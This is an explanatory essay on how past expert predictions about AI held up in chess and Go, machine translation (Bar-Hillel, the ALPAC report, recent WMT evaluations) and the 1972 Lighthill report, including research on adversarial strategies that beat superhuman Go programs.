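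Chess experts were slow to accept that computers could beat top players. At a 1984 conference, a panel could not agree whether a computer would ever beat the best human player, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*. Later in the decade, when asked whether a computer would beat a grandmaster before 2000, Garry Kasparov answered "No way" and offered to advise any grandmaster who had difficulty playing computers. Ten months later Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen, a former contender for the world title, as the machine's designers recall in *Gary K.Kasparov*.

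IBM hired members of that team and built Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, puts Kasparov's rate at two a second. Three of Deep Blue's designers, Murray Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), credit its success to a single-chip chess search engine, many of these chips working in parallel, search extensions that follow certain lines further than others, a complex evaluation function and a database of grandmaster games.

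Deep Blue's search extensions were the closest it came to zeroing in. When a line contained a forcing move, such as a check with only one good reply, the machine looked deeper there. But it found such lines by searching, and it spent most of its effort on moves that no competent player would consider. The match did not refute Dreyfus's description of how people play, but it did refute his expectation that a machine would need the same ability. It also refuted the view of McCarthy, an optimist about AI, that master-level play would require a program to recognise patterns as players do. A narrower claim, that no program would win by choosing moves as masters do, would have been right about Deep Blue.

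Dreyfus deserves credit for suggesting that a player who zeroed in on promising moves himself and let a machine count out the alternatives "would be a formidable opponent". From 1998, Kasparov helped organise matches in which each player had a computer partner, and for some years such partnerships beat people and computers playing alone. Engines have since become so strong that a human partner adds little.

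### Why Go was supposed to take a century

Deep Blue's method does not work for Go, in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997), published two months after Kasparov's defeat, gives an average of about 200 possible moves per turn, compared with 35 in chess. Over four turns (two by each player), there are about 1.5 million continuations in chess and 1.6 billion in Go. By the article's estimate, a Go machine as fast as Deep Blue would need a year and a half to look fourteen turns ahead for a single move, even after pruning.

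The wait would not have helped much, because nobody knew how to score the positions at the end. In chess, counting pieces gives a rough idea of who is winning. In Go, one stone can turn a large territory into a captured group, and experts judge by sensing whether a group is "alive" or "dead". David Fotland, who wrote one of the best programs, gave it about 1,100 patterns and 200 strategic ideas, which cut the 200 moves to five or ten. He called brute-force search "completely and utterly worthless for Go" and said a program had to "play smart like a person". The astrophysicist Piet Hut, a Go enthusiast, said it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans, "maybe even longer". He also said a reasonably intelligent person could beat every existing program after a few months' practice.

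Fotland's claim was about method, and it has held up. No program reached the top by searching Go the way Deep Blue searched chess. Tristan Cazenave, surveying the field before the breakthrough, likewise wrote that standard AI methods were useful to Go programs but could not produce a strong one, and that the game needed new methods. Hut forecast a date, softened by "may", and missed by about eighty years. He was right about the programs of 1997, but their weakness was almost no evidence of how long a new method would take to arrive.

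The first new method for Go was *Monte Carlo tree search*. A decade after Deep Blue, Scientific American's *Silicon Smackdown* reported that a new algorithm of this type could take on strong human players. The program plays many quick, partly random games to the end from the position being evaluated, counts how often each side wins, and then spends more of its games on the moves that have done well. It therefore doesn't need a formula to score unfinished positions. Programs using this method reached a good amateur level, though professionals still beat them in games without a handicap.

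### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, which David Silver and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2016, replaced most of the guesswork with neural networks. A *policy network* learned to predict the next move from 30 million positions in games between strong human players. It predicted correctly 57 percent of the time, and then improved its play by competing against versions of itself. A *value network* learned to estimate from the board alone who would win.

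The search combines the policy and value networks. On each pass, the program moves down the tree of possible moves, favouring those that have led to good results so far and those that the policy network rates highly but the search has rarely tried. When the program reaches a new position, it scores that position using the value network and a quick played-out game, then uses the score to update every move on the path. After many passes, it plays the move it has tried most often.

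AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none in October 2015. In March 2016, nineteen years after Hut spoke, it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, four games to one. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player (Wikipedia, *Computer Go*).

This time the program did zero in on a few moves. The policy network takes in the whole board at once and assigns those moves most of its probability before the program examines any line of play. Nobody wrote rules for choosing them. According to Silver and colleagues, AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions against Fan Hui than Deep Blue had against Kasparov, because it selected them more intelligently and judged them more precisely. Selecting moves first and then examining them is very close to what Dreyfus found in the chess player's comments, and AlphaGo did it on digital computers. One can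 still deny that the network has any fringe awareness of the board, but that is a claim about meaning.

AlphaGo first learned from human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, announced in October 2017, was given only the rules and started from random play. The program plays against itself using search, then trains the policy network to choose the moves that the search chose and the value estimate to match the results of the games. This improves the network because search makes it play better than it does alone. The program then repeats the process, using the improved network in the next round of search.

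AlphaZero applied the same procedure to chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. In a thousand chess games against Stockfish, the leading conventional engine, it won 155 and lost 6, while examining about 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million. Lighthill had said that the intelligence in a chess program came from the people who wrote its evaluation function. This was not true of AlphaZero in the sense he meant, because nobody had told it what a good position looked like. McCarthy's view also looks better after AlphaZero, because although programs could beat masters without pattern knowledge, AlphaZero used it to play better chess with far less searching. Stockfish's developers drew the same conclusion and added a neural network to their evaluation in 2020.

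### Strong play with no search

AlphaGo's descendants both zero in and count out. DeepMind's researchers tested AlphaGo Zero's network with the search switched off, so that it played the move it rated highest. Its rating was 3,055 on their scale, close to the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that had beaten Fan Hui. With search, its rating was 5,185. Zeroing in alone was therefore enough for roughly professional strength, and counting out added another 2,130 points.

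Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind went further in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024). They took ten million human games, had Stockfish score the moves available in each position, and trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict those scores. To play, the program picks the legal move the network rates highest. It reached a blitz rating of 2,895 against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level, though its rating against other programs was only about 2,300. It also had trouble finishing won games. Its only input was the current position, so it could not detect when it was repeating moves, and when several moves looked winning it sometimes switched between them without making progress.

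The network learned from an engine that does search, so some counting out went into its training, and there may be some in its play as well. Erik Jenner and colleagues (2024) examined the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source relative of AlphaZero, and found that its internal activity represented future moves. In positions with one clearly best line, a simple detector could use this activity to identify the network's own move after next with 92 percent accuracy. A trained network may therefore look ahead a little even when it appears to choose a move at a single glance. Dreyfus treated zeroing in and counting out as different in kind, but this is some evidence that the line between them is blurred, at least in machines.

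### Where play still breaks

Superhuman Go programs can lose to much weaker opponents. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs available. Ordinary amateurs could beat this new program, but it won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Its main strategy was to let KataGo surround a small group with a ring of stones, and then to surround the ring. KataGo evaluates the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, learned the strategy and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

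The program likely never learned to judge such rings because they hardly ever appear when it plays itself. More search helps, but the attack still won most games when KataGo examined millions of positions per move, because the same mistaken judgement guides the search away from the danger. Dreyfus saw the risk that heuristics would discard the line of play that matters, and that risk remains now that programs learn their heuristics instead of following written rules.

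The weakness has also proved hard to fix. Tom Tseng and colleagues (2024) tested three defences, including training KataGo on examples of the attack. Each gave some protection against the original adversary, but newly trained adversaries beat all three, and one of them won 91 percent of its games against KataGo's patched network. People have blind spots too, but a professional would probably not lose fourteen games to the same attack.

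General-purpose language models have been much weaker at chess than dedicated chess programs. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a 2023 OpenAI model, played at a rating of around 1,750, the level of a decent club player, when it continued the written record of a game, but it sometimes made illegal moves. Later chat models were often worse. Sai Kolasani, Maxim Saplin and colleagues (2025) tested more than fifty models against an opponent that moved at random, and many struggled to finish games or win consistently. In August 2025, Google's Kaggle platform held a knockout tournament for eight leading models. OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 in the final by four games to none, while Kimi K2 was eliminated because it could not consistently make legal moves. Former world champion Magnus Carlsen guessed that o3's play in the tournament merited a rating of about 1,200.

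In February 2026 Google listed its own Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash at the top of the platform's chess ranking, but that ranking compares language models only with one another. Developers have released several generations of models since o3, so o3's rating is a poor guide to how well the models of late 2026 play. A model that can run code can also easily get around the weakness by writing or downloading a chess engine and letting it choose the moves.

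## Machine translation

Translation, unlike chess, often takes knowledge of ordinary life, because many words have several meanings and the translator has to pick the right one. People often cite two documents from the 1960s as evidence that experts thought machines would never translate well. In one, Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, the logician who collected failed prophecies, did argue that this was impossible. The other, a report by a committee that advised the American government, makes no such claim.

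### The box in the pen

Bar-Hillel believed that in June 1952 he was the only person in the world who spent more than half his working time on machine translation. He estimated that by the end of 1958 the field had the equivalent of 200 to 250 full-time workers and spent about $3 million a year. He visited most of the American groups that autumn and published his assessment in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960). He thought quick early progress had misled researchers into believing that a working system was close, when they had solved many problems but only the easy ones.

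Yehoshua Bar-Hillel criticized the goal of *fully automatic high quality translation*, meaning output as good as an average qualified translator's, with nobody correcting it. He believed he had something close to a proof that this was unattainable, "not only in the near future but altogether".

*A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, an appendix to the survey (Bar-Hillel, 1960), based its argument on a four-sentence story. Little John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it. The third sentence is "The box was in the pen," and in the fourth John is very happy. Bar-Hillel assumed that "pen" could mean only a writing instrument or an enclosure where small children play. Any competent reader picks the enclosure at once, but Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program will enable an electronic computer" to do so, except by an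 arbitrary trick that would fail on the next example.

His reason was that grammar doesn't help, since both meanings of "pen" are nouns that fit the sentence. Readers choose the right one because they know that a toy box is larger than a writing pen and smaller than a playpen. Translation programs had no such facts about objects, only dictionaries and rules of language.

Bar-Hillel was also attacking an idea of Warren Weaver, the American mathematician whose 1949 memorandum prompted much of the early research. Weaver had suggested that a machine could settle the meaning of a word by looking at N words on either side of it, if N was large enough. Bar-Hillel replied that this works for intelligent readers because they bring their own knowledge to the text, whereas a machine could store the whole book and still lack the fact it needed. He gave a second example, in which a program translates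 "pen" into French as *plume* whenever a related word such as "inkstand" is nearby. It gets "The pen was in the inkstand" right and "The inkstand was in the pen" wrong, although the two sentences contain the same words.

When Bar-Hillel put this to colleagues, they usually asked why nobody could just give the machine the missing knowledge. He answered that the machine would need a universal encyclopedia, which he called "utterly chimerical", partly because people can infer endlessly many facts that they have never stored. He granted that one could imagine a machine making the same inferences, but he knew of no serious proposal for getting it to make them when a person would.

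That concession weakens the argument considerably. "No imaginable program" has become "no serious proposal so far", and the appendix concludes only that high-quality automatic translation is out of the question "for the foreseeable future". The example supports a method claim, that a dictionary, a grammar and the surrounding words are not enough. But Bar-Hillel's statement about the pen is an in-principle claim and has to be scored as one.

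He also admitted that he had no idea how often such sentences occur, and that a whole article might contain none. But because they occur sometimes, he thought someone would have to check everything, so he recommended that machines produce drafts for human editors. In a 1971 essay he stressed that the quality of a translation depends on who is reading it and why. This left more room for rough machine output but did not affect the argument about the pen.

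### What the government's committee measured

The Department of Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Science Foundation had paid for translation research for about a decade when they asked for outside advice. The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee gave it in *Language and Machines* (1966), usually called the ALPAC report. John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories chaired the committee. The other members who stayed until the report was finished were the psychologist John Carroll, the linguist Eric Hamp, the computer scientist Alan Perlis, David Hays of RAND, and Anthony Oettinger, who built the Harvard mechanical dictionary.

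Hays and Oettinger had both run translation projects, but Oettinger had lost faith in fully automatic high-quality translation. In 1963 he called the outlook "grim" for anyone still hoping for it. Part of the trouble was grammatical ambiguity. His group's program found several structures for "Time flies like an arrow", including one in which insects called time flies are fond of an arrow. The committee reported that linguists had thought most ordinary sentences grammatically unambiguous until computers began to parse them.

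The committee defined machine translation as going from a machine-readable text to a useful translation without human translation or editing. By that definition, it wrote, there had been "no machine translation of general scientific text, and none is in immediate prospect". It had several kinds of evidence:

- **Editing.** After eight years of work, the project at Georgetown University tried to produce useful output in 1962 and had to have people correct it. The corrected version took slightly longer than ordinary human translation and cost more.
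- **Reading tests.** Physics readers who used raw machine output were 10 percent less accurate and 21 percent slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29 percent lower. With corrected output, the gaps were 3, 11 and 13 percent.
- **Intelligibility and fidelity.** In Carroll's experiment, raters scored how easily they could understand each translated sentence. They then judged how much more they learned from the original, since a faithful translation leaves little to learn. Machine output did worse than human translation on both measures.
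- **Cost and speed.** The Air Force's corrected machine translations cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words, against $33 from contractors, and took 109 days on average. Another government service charged $16 per 1,000 English words, and experts preferred its text.

The committee also printed the output of four systems on a Russian article about space biology. The Russian word *luk* means both "onion" and "bow", and two systems printed "onion/bow" in a list of plants. One system translated the Russian for guinea pigs as "maritime piglets", and the Air Force's program translated the Russian for cells of various tissues as "cages of different fabrics". Bar-Hillel had estimated that the best methods left at least five or six words in a typical twenty-word scientific sentence with more than one possible translation. These samples make his estimate plausible. A 1954 demonstration by Georgetown and IBM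 had looked much better ("TNT is produced from coal"), but only because its sentences were simple or specially selected.

The committee wrote that nobody could rule out machine translation arriving suddenly or quickly, "but we feel that this is very unlikely". It quoted a letter from Victor Yngve, a translation researcher at MIT, who was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible and economical, though nobody could say when. The members agreed that it was wise to continue the work "in the name of science", but not in the expectation that it would soon improve practical translation.

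This is a state report followed by a near-term forecast, and both were right. The committee did not claim that machine translation was impossible.

The 1966 ALPAC report recommended supporting computational linguistics as a science and, separately, funding aids for human translators, such as better glossaries and ways to measure translation quality. Reviewers worried that officials would read the report as a reason to stop funding language research, so Pierce, the committee's chairman, added a request for $2.5 million to $3 million a year for four or five research centres. American agencies had spent about $20 million on machine translation and related work over ten years. They cut most of this funding after the report, and it stayed low for more than a decade. The slow progress of the 1970s is therefore weak evidence about how hard the problem was. Work continued elsewhere, and from the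 late 1970s a Canadian system called Météo translated weather bulletins, whose vocabulary is small enough for written rules to cover.

The committee's judgement of demand has held up less well. One government service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 in an average month, so the members saw no shortage and no pressing need. But they counted only translations that someone would pay a person to do. Today people do much of their machine translation to read websites and messages that nobody would have paid to translate.

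### How later methods choose a meaning

A system of hand-written rules can handle "The box was in the pen" if someone records a typical size for every object and adds a rule that a container must be larger than its contents. Someone must also record that ink fits in a writing pen, that a box can be a tiny jewel box, and so on for every other noun and preposition, and Bar-Hillel was right that nobody would finish that work.

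In the late 1980s, researchers at IBM began to estimate translations from large collections of text that people had already translated. To translate an English sentence *e* into French, their program looks for the French sentence *f* that maximises

P(*f*) × P(*e* | *f*).

The first term measures how plausible *f* is as French, and the second how likely *e* is as its English counterpart. Later systems stored short sequences of words and their translations in a *phrase table*. Suppose "pen" corresponds to *stylo* (a writing pen) in 90 percent of the examples and to *parc* (a playpen) in 2 percent. The program will then write *stylo* unless a phrase in the table or the adjacent French words strongly favour *parc*. It can't use the mention of the toy box two sentences earlier, because these systems normally translated one sentence at a time. The example shows why Bar-Hillel had warned against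 letting a machine decide by frequency alone.

Neural networks replaced phrase tables in the main translation services from about 2016. A network represents each word as a list of numbers, and the attention mechanism changes that list according to the other words in the text. For each pair of words the network computes a relevance score *s*. It turns the scores into weights that add up to one,

weight of word *j* = exp(*s*ⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*s*ₖ),

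and then adds a weighted mix of information from all the words to the original representation.

This invented example uses one number where a real network uses hundreds or thousands. Positive values mean "writing instrument" and negative values mean "playpen". The word "pen" starts at +1, because most pens in the training text are for writing. Its relevance scores are 2 for "toy", 1 for "in" and 1 for itself, which give weights of about 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. "Toy" contributes −3, "in" contributes 0 and "pen" contributes +1, so the weighted mix is about −1.5. Adding this to the starting value gives −0.5, so "pen" is now closer in meaning to "playpen". A real network repeats these steps many times. It also encodes word order, so it can treat "The inkstand was in the pen" differently from "The pen was in the inkstand".

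A network might still get the right answer without having learned anything about size, because toys and playpens often appear together. Researchers have therefore built test sets of ambiguous words. In 2022, Niccolò Campolungo and colleagues tested commercial and research systems on one of these sets and found a strong bias towards each word's most common meanings, a less severe form of the weakness in the phrase tables. The next year, Vivek Iyer and colleagues found that large language models, when suitably prompted or given further training, matched or beat specialised translation systems on sentences with ambiguous words in four of five language directions.

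Language models learn from far more text than anyone has ever translated. Stories and product descriptions often describe things that fit inside other things, and a model predicts the next word better if it learns those patterns. It then acquires much of the universal encyclopedia that Bar-Hillel thought chimerical, without anyone having to write it.

Bar-Hillel's claim about the pen no longer holds. Current language models easily recognize that the "pen" in his story is a playpen, as anyone can check by pasting the story in. But the example is famous, and the models' training text includes many discussions of it, so the ambiguity tests and the general quality of translation are better evidence. Programs could not translate this well if they could not choose between meanings.

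Weaver was more right than Bar-Hillel allowed. A machine can work out a word's meaning from the surrounding words, provided that it has already learned from an enormous amount of other text. Bar-Hillel was right that the paragraph alone was not enough, but he wrongly assumed that people would have to supply the remaining knowledge fact by fact.

### The claim of human parity in 2018

Translating as well as a person takes much more than choosing the right meaning of one word. In March 2018, Hany Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft announced that they had reached human parity in translating news from Chinese to English. Bilingual raters scored sentences translated by their system and by professional translators, and the difference was not statistically significant.

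Two groups re-examined the result within months. Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk asked professional translators to compare the same system's output with human translations. The translators had no clear preference on accuracy when they saw isolated sentences, but they preferred the human version when they saw whole articles. Some errors can't be seen in a single sentence, such as a name that changes spelling between paragraphs or a pronoun that refers to the wrong person.

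Antonio Toral and colleagues found that about half of the Chinese sentences in the test were themselves translations from English. Translated text tends to be simpler and easier to translate back. The human translators did better on sentences originally written in Chinese, so the claim of parity was true only of a test that favoured the machine.

### The human evaluations of 2025 and 2026

The annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs the field's main competition. Its 2025 edition avoided both problems by using original source texts and showing them to evaluators as documents. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reports that in the previous year's competition, human translations were in the leading group for 7 of 11 language pairs, and the best English-to-Spanish output was close to flawless.

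For 2025 the organisers made the test harder by selecting news, speech and social media posts that a program predicted would be difficult to translate. For most language pairs, evaluators marked each error as minor or major and then scored the passage from 0 to 100. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that human translations reached the leading group in only 6 of the 15 pairs that included them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best or joint best system in 14 of 16 pairs, and in 10 of those it equalled or beat the human translation.

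| Language pair, 2025 | Human translation | Best system |
|---|---|---|
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 (Algharb, a competition entry) |
| English to Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 (GPT-4.1) |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
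| English to Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| English to Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

Scores are comparable only within a row, because each language pair had its own evaluators. The human translators were professionals, but Kocmi and colleagues point out that nobody revised their work as carefully as a publisher or a court would require. So the best system of 2025 was about as good as ordinary professional translation in many languages, and clearly worse in some. Ordinary professional translation is also the standard Bar-Hillel chose, since he said he was comparing averages and not asking for perfection.

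The scores also depend on how carefully people check the translations. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) had experts re-annotate English-to-Russian translations from the 2024 competition. The original scores could not distinguish between seven of the eight systems, while the new method sorted the eight into seven levels. The experts rated machine systems above the human translation on accuracy.

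Human translators appear to do better in the 2026 results. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the published scores for sixteen language pairs and found that translations people made from scratch came first among 44 entries. Machine drafts that people had corrected came eighth when scores were averaged over passages and second when they were averaged over documents. However, only six of the sixteen pairs had human entries, and evaluators judged different entries on different texts, so Kanojia and colleagues treat the ranking as descriptive only.

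Their own entry, which picked one translation per document from a pool produced by seven models, allows a stricter comparison on identical passages. It scored 78.0, while people scored 83.7. About half of the difference came from spoken material, which made up a fifth of the passages. The models received this material as automatic transcripts of videos. People scored 83.4 on speech and 83.8 on everything else, while the entry scored 69.2 and 80.2. The entry also chose poorly in about a third of passages, using a much worse translation from a smaller model. Where it used a translation by GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, it matched the strongest systems or came close. Developers have released stronger models since.

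Bar-Hillel's broader claim, that fully automatic high-quality translation is unattainable "altogether", has proved false for written text in several major languages. His weaker claim, about the foreseeable future, was correct, since reaching that quality took well over fifty years. In the best evidence from 2025 and 2026, people still translated Icelandic and transcribed speech better than machines did, though not by enough to suggest a permanent barrier.

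### What remains weak

Literary translation is hard to judge from these competitions. In 2025 literary texts received the highest scores of any type, but the English test material was two chapters of one amateur story, and the organisers had not selected it for difficulty. Kocmi and colleagues add that evaluators who count errors may give high marks to a translation that is correct but loses the author's voice. Ran Zhang, Wei Zhao and Steffen Eger measured this problem in 2024. When evaluators marked errors, nearly 60 percent of published human translations scored no better than machine versions, but when evaluators picked the best and worst versions, they favoured the human one at least 80 percent of the time. The machine versions were more literal and less varied.

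Some evidence, however, suggests that machines can produce idiomatic phrasing. For the 2025 competition, a researcher reread 40 documents translated into Serbian and marked passages that departed from the English wording but sounded completely natural. These passages made up about 4 percent of the words in the human translation and about 3.5 percent in Gemini's. A system that ranked in the middle reached 5.7 percent but also made many grammatical errors. Idiomatic phrasing is still only a small part of what makes a good translation of a novel.

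Languages with little written text are a clearer weakness. The competition's organisers called the Maasai translations largely unusable. Systems often produced Swahili instead, which many Maasai people speak but which is from a different language family. The human translation scored under 10 as well, and evaluators agreed less than for any other language pair, so the Maasai scores can't be used to judge how far machines are from a good translator. Bhojpuri, a language of northern India and Nepal related to Hindi, did very well in the same test, so languages poorly served by technology aren't always translated badly.

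The gap seems to be closing quickly. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026) reports that the team's largest translation model averages 91.5 out of 100 when translating between Chinese and 64 less-resourced languages, up from 63.9 for the previous version. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 score about 94 on the same test.

Other language models gave those scores, however, and automatic scoring can be badly wrong. Kanojia and colleagues used three automatic measures to choose among candidate translations and found that 154 of the 3,277 chosen appeared to be in the wrong language. Nine of those were false alarms, but most of the rest were in fluent Russian or Ukrainian instead of the required Kazakh, Belarusian or Armenian.

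Modern machine translation errors are often grammatical and plausible, so they are harder to notice than "maritime piglets", which a reader in 1966 could see was a mistake. Bar-Hillel foresaw a version of this problem. He thought it dangerous to aim for smooth output that was right only about 95 percent of the time, because readers would have few clues to which 5 percent was wrong. He wrote that such a translation would be of low quality "in a misleading and soothing disguise".

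Errors also remain common in some systems. On 5,000 samples of real-world text, 56 percent of the outputs of Tencent's previous model had at least one accuracy problem, and 21 percent left something out or added something. The new model cuts omissions and additions by 74 percent, but they still occur in roughly one output in eighteen. Standard tests can hide such differences between systems. In *HardMTBench*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that 22 systems scored within eight points of one another on a common Chinese-English test, and built a harder one from fields such as finance, healthcare and law.

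In fields such as medicine, a single error can matter more than average accuracy. Breena Taira and colleagues tested Google Translate on emergency-department instructions in 2021. It kept the meaning in 94 percent of the Spanish translations but only 55 percent of the Armenian ones, and it turned advice to take ibuprofen for pain into advice to take an anti-tank missile. Current systems are much better, but a patient who cannot read the original still cannot notice a plausible mistake in a dose. Bar-Hillel's recommendation that a qualified person check the output therefore remains sensible in these fields, even for languages where the machine now makes fewer errors than the average translator.

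## General-purpose problem solving and the Lighthill report

Bar-Hillel thought translation programs would fail because nobody could write down everything a translator knows. In his 1972 survey, James Lighthill reached a similar conclusion about AI as a whole. He thought programs could do well in narrow fields that people had described to them in detail, but he saw no sign that anyone could build a general-purpose one.

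The Science Research Council, the main funder of British university science, was receiving more applications for AI research, and the group at Edinburgh wanted an expensive American computer. The Council's chairman asked Lighthill for an independent view from outside the field, and Lighthill spent about two months reading and talking to researchers. He may not have been fully independent. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found that the Council had given him a preliminary steer. Communications of the ACM's *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* states that the report's purpose was to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh.

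### Three categories and one obstacle

*Artificial Intelligence* (Lighthill, 1972) divided the field into three categories. Category A, advanced automation, covered machines with a practical job, such as reading print or assembling products. Category C covered computer models of the brain and nervous system. Lighthill approved of both, though each had achieved less than its researchers had hoped. Category B was meant to connect them, and he said the letter stood for both "bridge" and "building robots". He used "robot" to mean anything that imitates human abilities without doing a useful job, including a program with no body, so research on general problem solving belonged to B. He judged B a failure and doubted that AI was a single field without it.

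Lighthill noticed that programs worked only when their programmers had put in "a really substantial quantity of human knowledge" about the problem. One of his best examples was DENDRAL, which inferred the structure of chemicals from mass-spectrometer readings and relied on a detailed study of how the two relate. Programs meant to solve any kind of problem had always disappointed. Even Terry Winograd's much-admired language program could discuss only blocks on a table.

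Lighthill's explanation was the combinatorial explosion. Suppose a program has to plan a day of errands and can only measure the length of a route. It can put five errands in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders, and each extra errand multiplies the total by a larger number than the last one did.

| Errands | Possible orders | Time to check them at a million a second |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 120 | About a ten-thousandth of a second |
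| 10 | 3,628,800 | 3.6 seconds |
| 15 | 1.3 trillion | 15 days |
| 20 | 2.4 quintillion | 77,000 years |

In the 15 days this computer takes for 15 errands, a computer a thousand times faster could handle only 17. This is why Lighthill thought the combinatorial explosion would quickly cancel out the benefit of faster machines.

Knowledge helps much more than speed. Suppose someone tells the program that the 20 errands fall into four neighbourhoods of five and should be done one neighbourhood at a time. The program then has to consider only 120 possible orders within each neighbourhood, or 480 in all, and 24 orders of the neighbourhoods, for a total of 504. It may miss the best route, but it will find a reasonable one almost instantly. Such advice is called a heuristic, and Lighthill stressed that a person had to supply it. A general program would need similar advice about everything, and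 the more facts it stored, the more ways there would be to combine them.

Lighthill was right about exhaustive search, but his argument did not account for the possibility that a machine might learn its own heuristics. He did consider learning, but in speech recognition, for example, he thought it feasible only for a tiny vocabulary such as the ten digits.

### How his verdicts turned out

| Lighthill's verdict in 1972 | Kind of claim | Score |
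|---|---|---|
| Recognition of handwriting "appears completely out of reach" | State report | Fair when written; the barrier has since fallen |
| Large sums spent on recognising ordinary speech were "wholly wasted" | State report | Too harsh; the barrier has since fallen |
| A general-purpose program "seems as remote as ever" | State report | Right |
| Nobody should expect a highly general system that learns and handles a large body of knowledge in the 20th century | Dated forecast | Right |
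| AI will split apart over the next 25 years | Dated forecast | Partly right, but the trend later reversed |

In *Lighthill 17 years on*, Lam (1990), a former civil servant, found the report's verdict on handwriting still mainly true. The exceptions were signature checking and Japanese systems that read clearly written characters, and he thought postal codes might be next. Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs had already trained a neural network on 7,291 handwritten digits from American mail in 1989. It misread 5 percent of new digits, or 1 percent when the least certain 12 percent were set aside. Reading whole lines of handwriting took longer to achieve. In 2021 Microsoft's TrOCR got about 2.9 percent of characters wrong on a standard collection of English handwriting. Mark Humphries and colleagues found in 2024 that general-purpose language models got roughly 6 or 7 percent wrong on English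 documents from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Such models can also replace an unusual old spelling with a modern one, which a historian may not notice.

Speech recognition is usually measured by *word error rate*, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. In 1990, Lam knew of no product that recognised continuous speech. Dragon NaturallySpeaking, which did, went on sale in 1997. In 2016 a Microsoft system reached a word error rate of 5.9 percent on recorded telephone conversations, the same as professional transcribers. NVIDIA's Canary-Qwen, released in 2025, had an error rate of about 1.6 percent on clearly read audiobooks but about 10 percent on meetings. Some systems also invent text. In 2024, Allison Koenecke and colleagues found that about 1 percent of their transcripts from OpenAI's Whisper contained phrases or sentences that nobody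 had said.

The money was not wholly wasted, because American research in the early 1970s produced the method behind the first dictation products. In 1975 James Baker described a system that treated speech as a sequence of hidden states, such as parts of sounds. With 10 possible states at each of 100 moments, there are 10¹⁰⁰ sequences. But if the next state depends only on the current one, the program needs to keep only the best sequence leading to each state, because any continuation of a worse one would also improve by switching to the best. That takes 10 × 10 comparisons at each moment, or about 10,000 in all, and still finds the best sequence overall. Richard Bellman, who had mocked Simon's forecasts, developed the general technique in the 1950s. Lighthill had blamed the combinatorial explosion for the poor prospects of speech recognition, but in this case the technique avoided it without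 approximation.

Lighthill deserves more credit for his forecast about general systems. Scientists he called "able and respected" had written to him that an all-purpose intelligence was possible in the 1980s and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. Michie took such dates seriously enough to run a survey at a conference in June 1972, asking when machines would approach adult human intelligence, on a scale from five to fifty years (Powell, 2023, *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*). Lighthill was right to disagree with the scientists' predictions, which proved wrong. He declined to speculate beyond the end of the century, so his forecast was not a claim that general AI would never arrive.

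His forecast that the field would split is harder to judge. Vision, speech and robotics developed their own methods and conferences, and in 1986 Lighthill told an interviewer that AI had developed "very much as I forecast". But researchers also founded a national AI association in the United States in 1979, and Lam thought Lighthill had been too unwilling to see the field's parts as having anything in common. After 2012, similar neural networks became the standard method in vision, speech and translation, which brought these subjects closer together again. Lighthill had listed neural networks under category C, as models of the brain. Engineers used them for the practical tasks in category A, which produced the sort of general program he had given up on in category B.

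### The replies and the televised debate

In his reply in the volume by Lighthill and colleagues, the psychologist Stuart Sutherland proposed that B should stand for "basic" research, aimed at finding out what mechanisms can produce intelligent behaviour. Lighthill had also suggested that men might build robots to compensate for being unable to give birth. Sutherland answered that a scientist's unconscious motives have no bearing on the value of the work.

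Sutherland agreed that nobody could search every possibility, but said AI researchers had known this for years. His reply was the best of those to Lighthill because it identified what was missing, a program with general heuristics that could develop its own specific ones for each new field. He admitted that no such program was in sight but saw no proof that one was impossible, and he called Lighthill's doubts about large knowledge bases "almost an act of faith".

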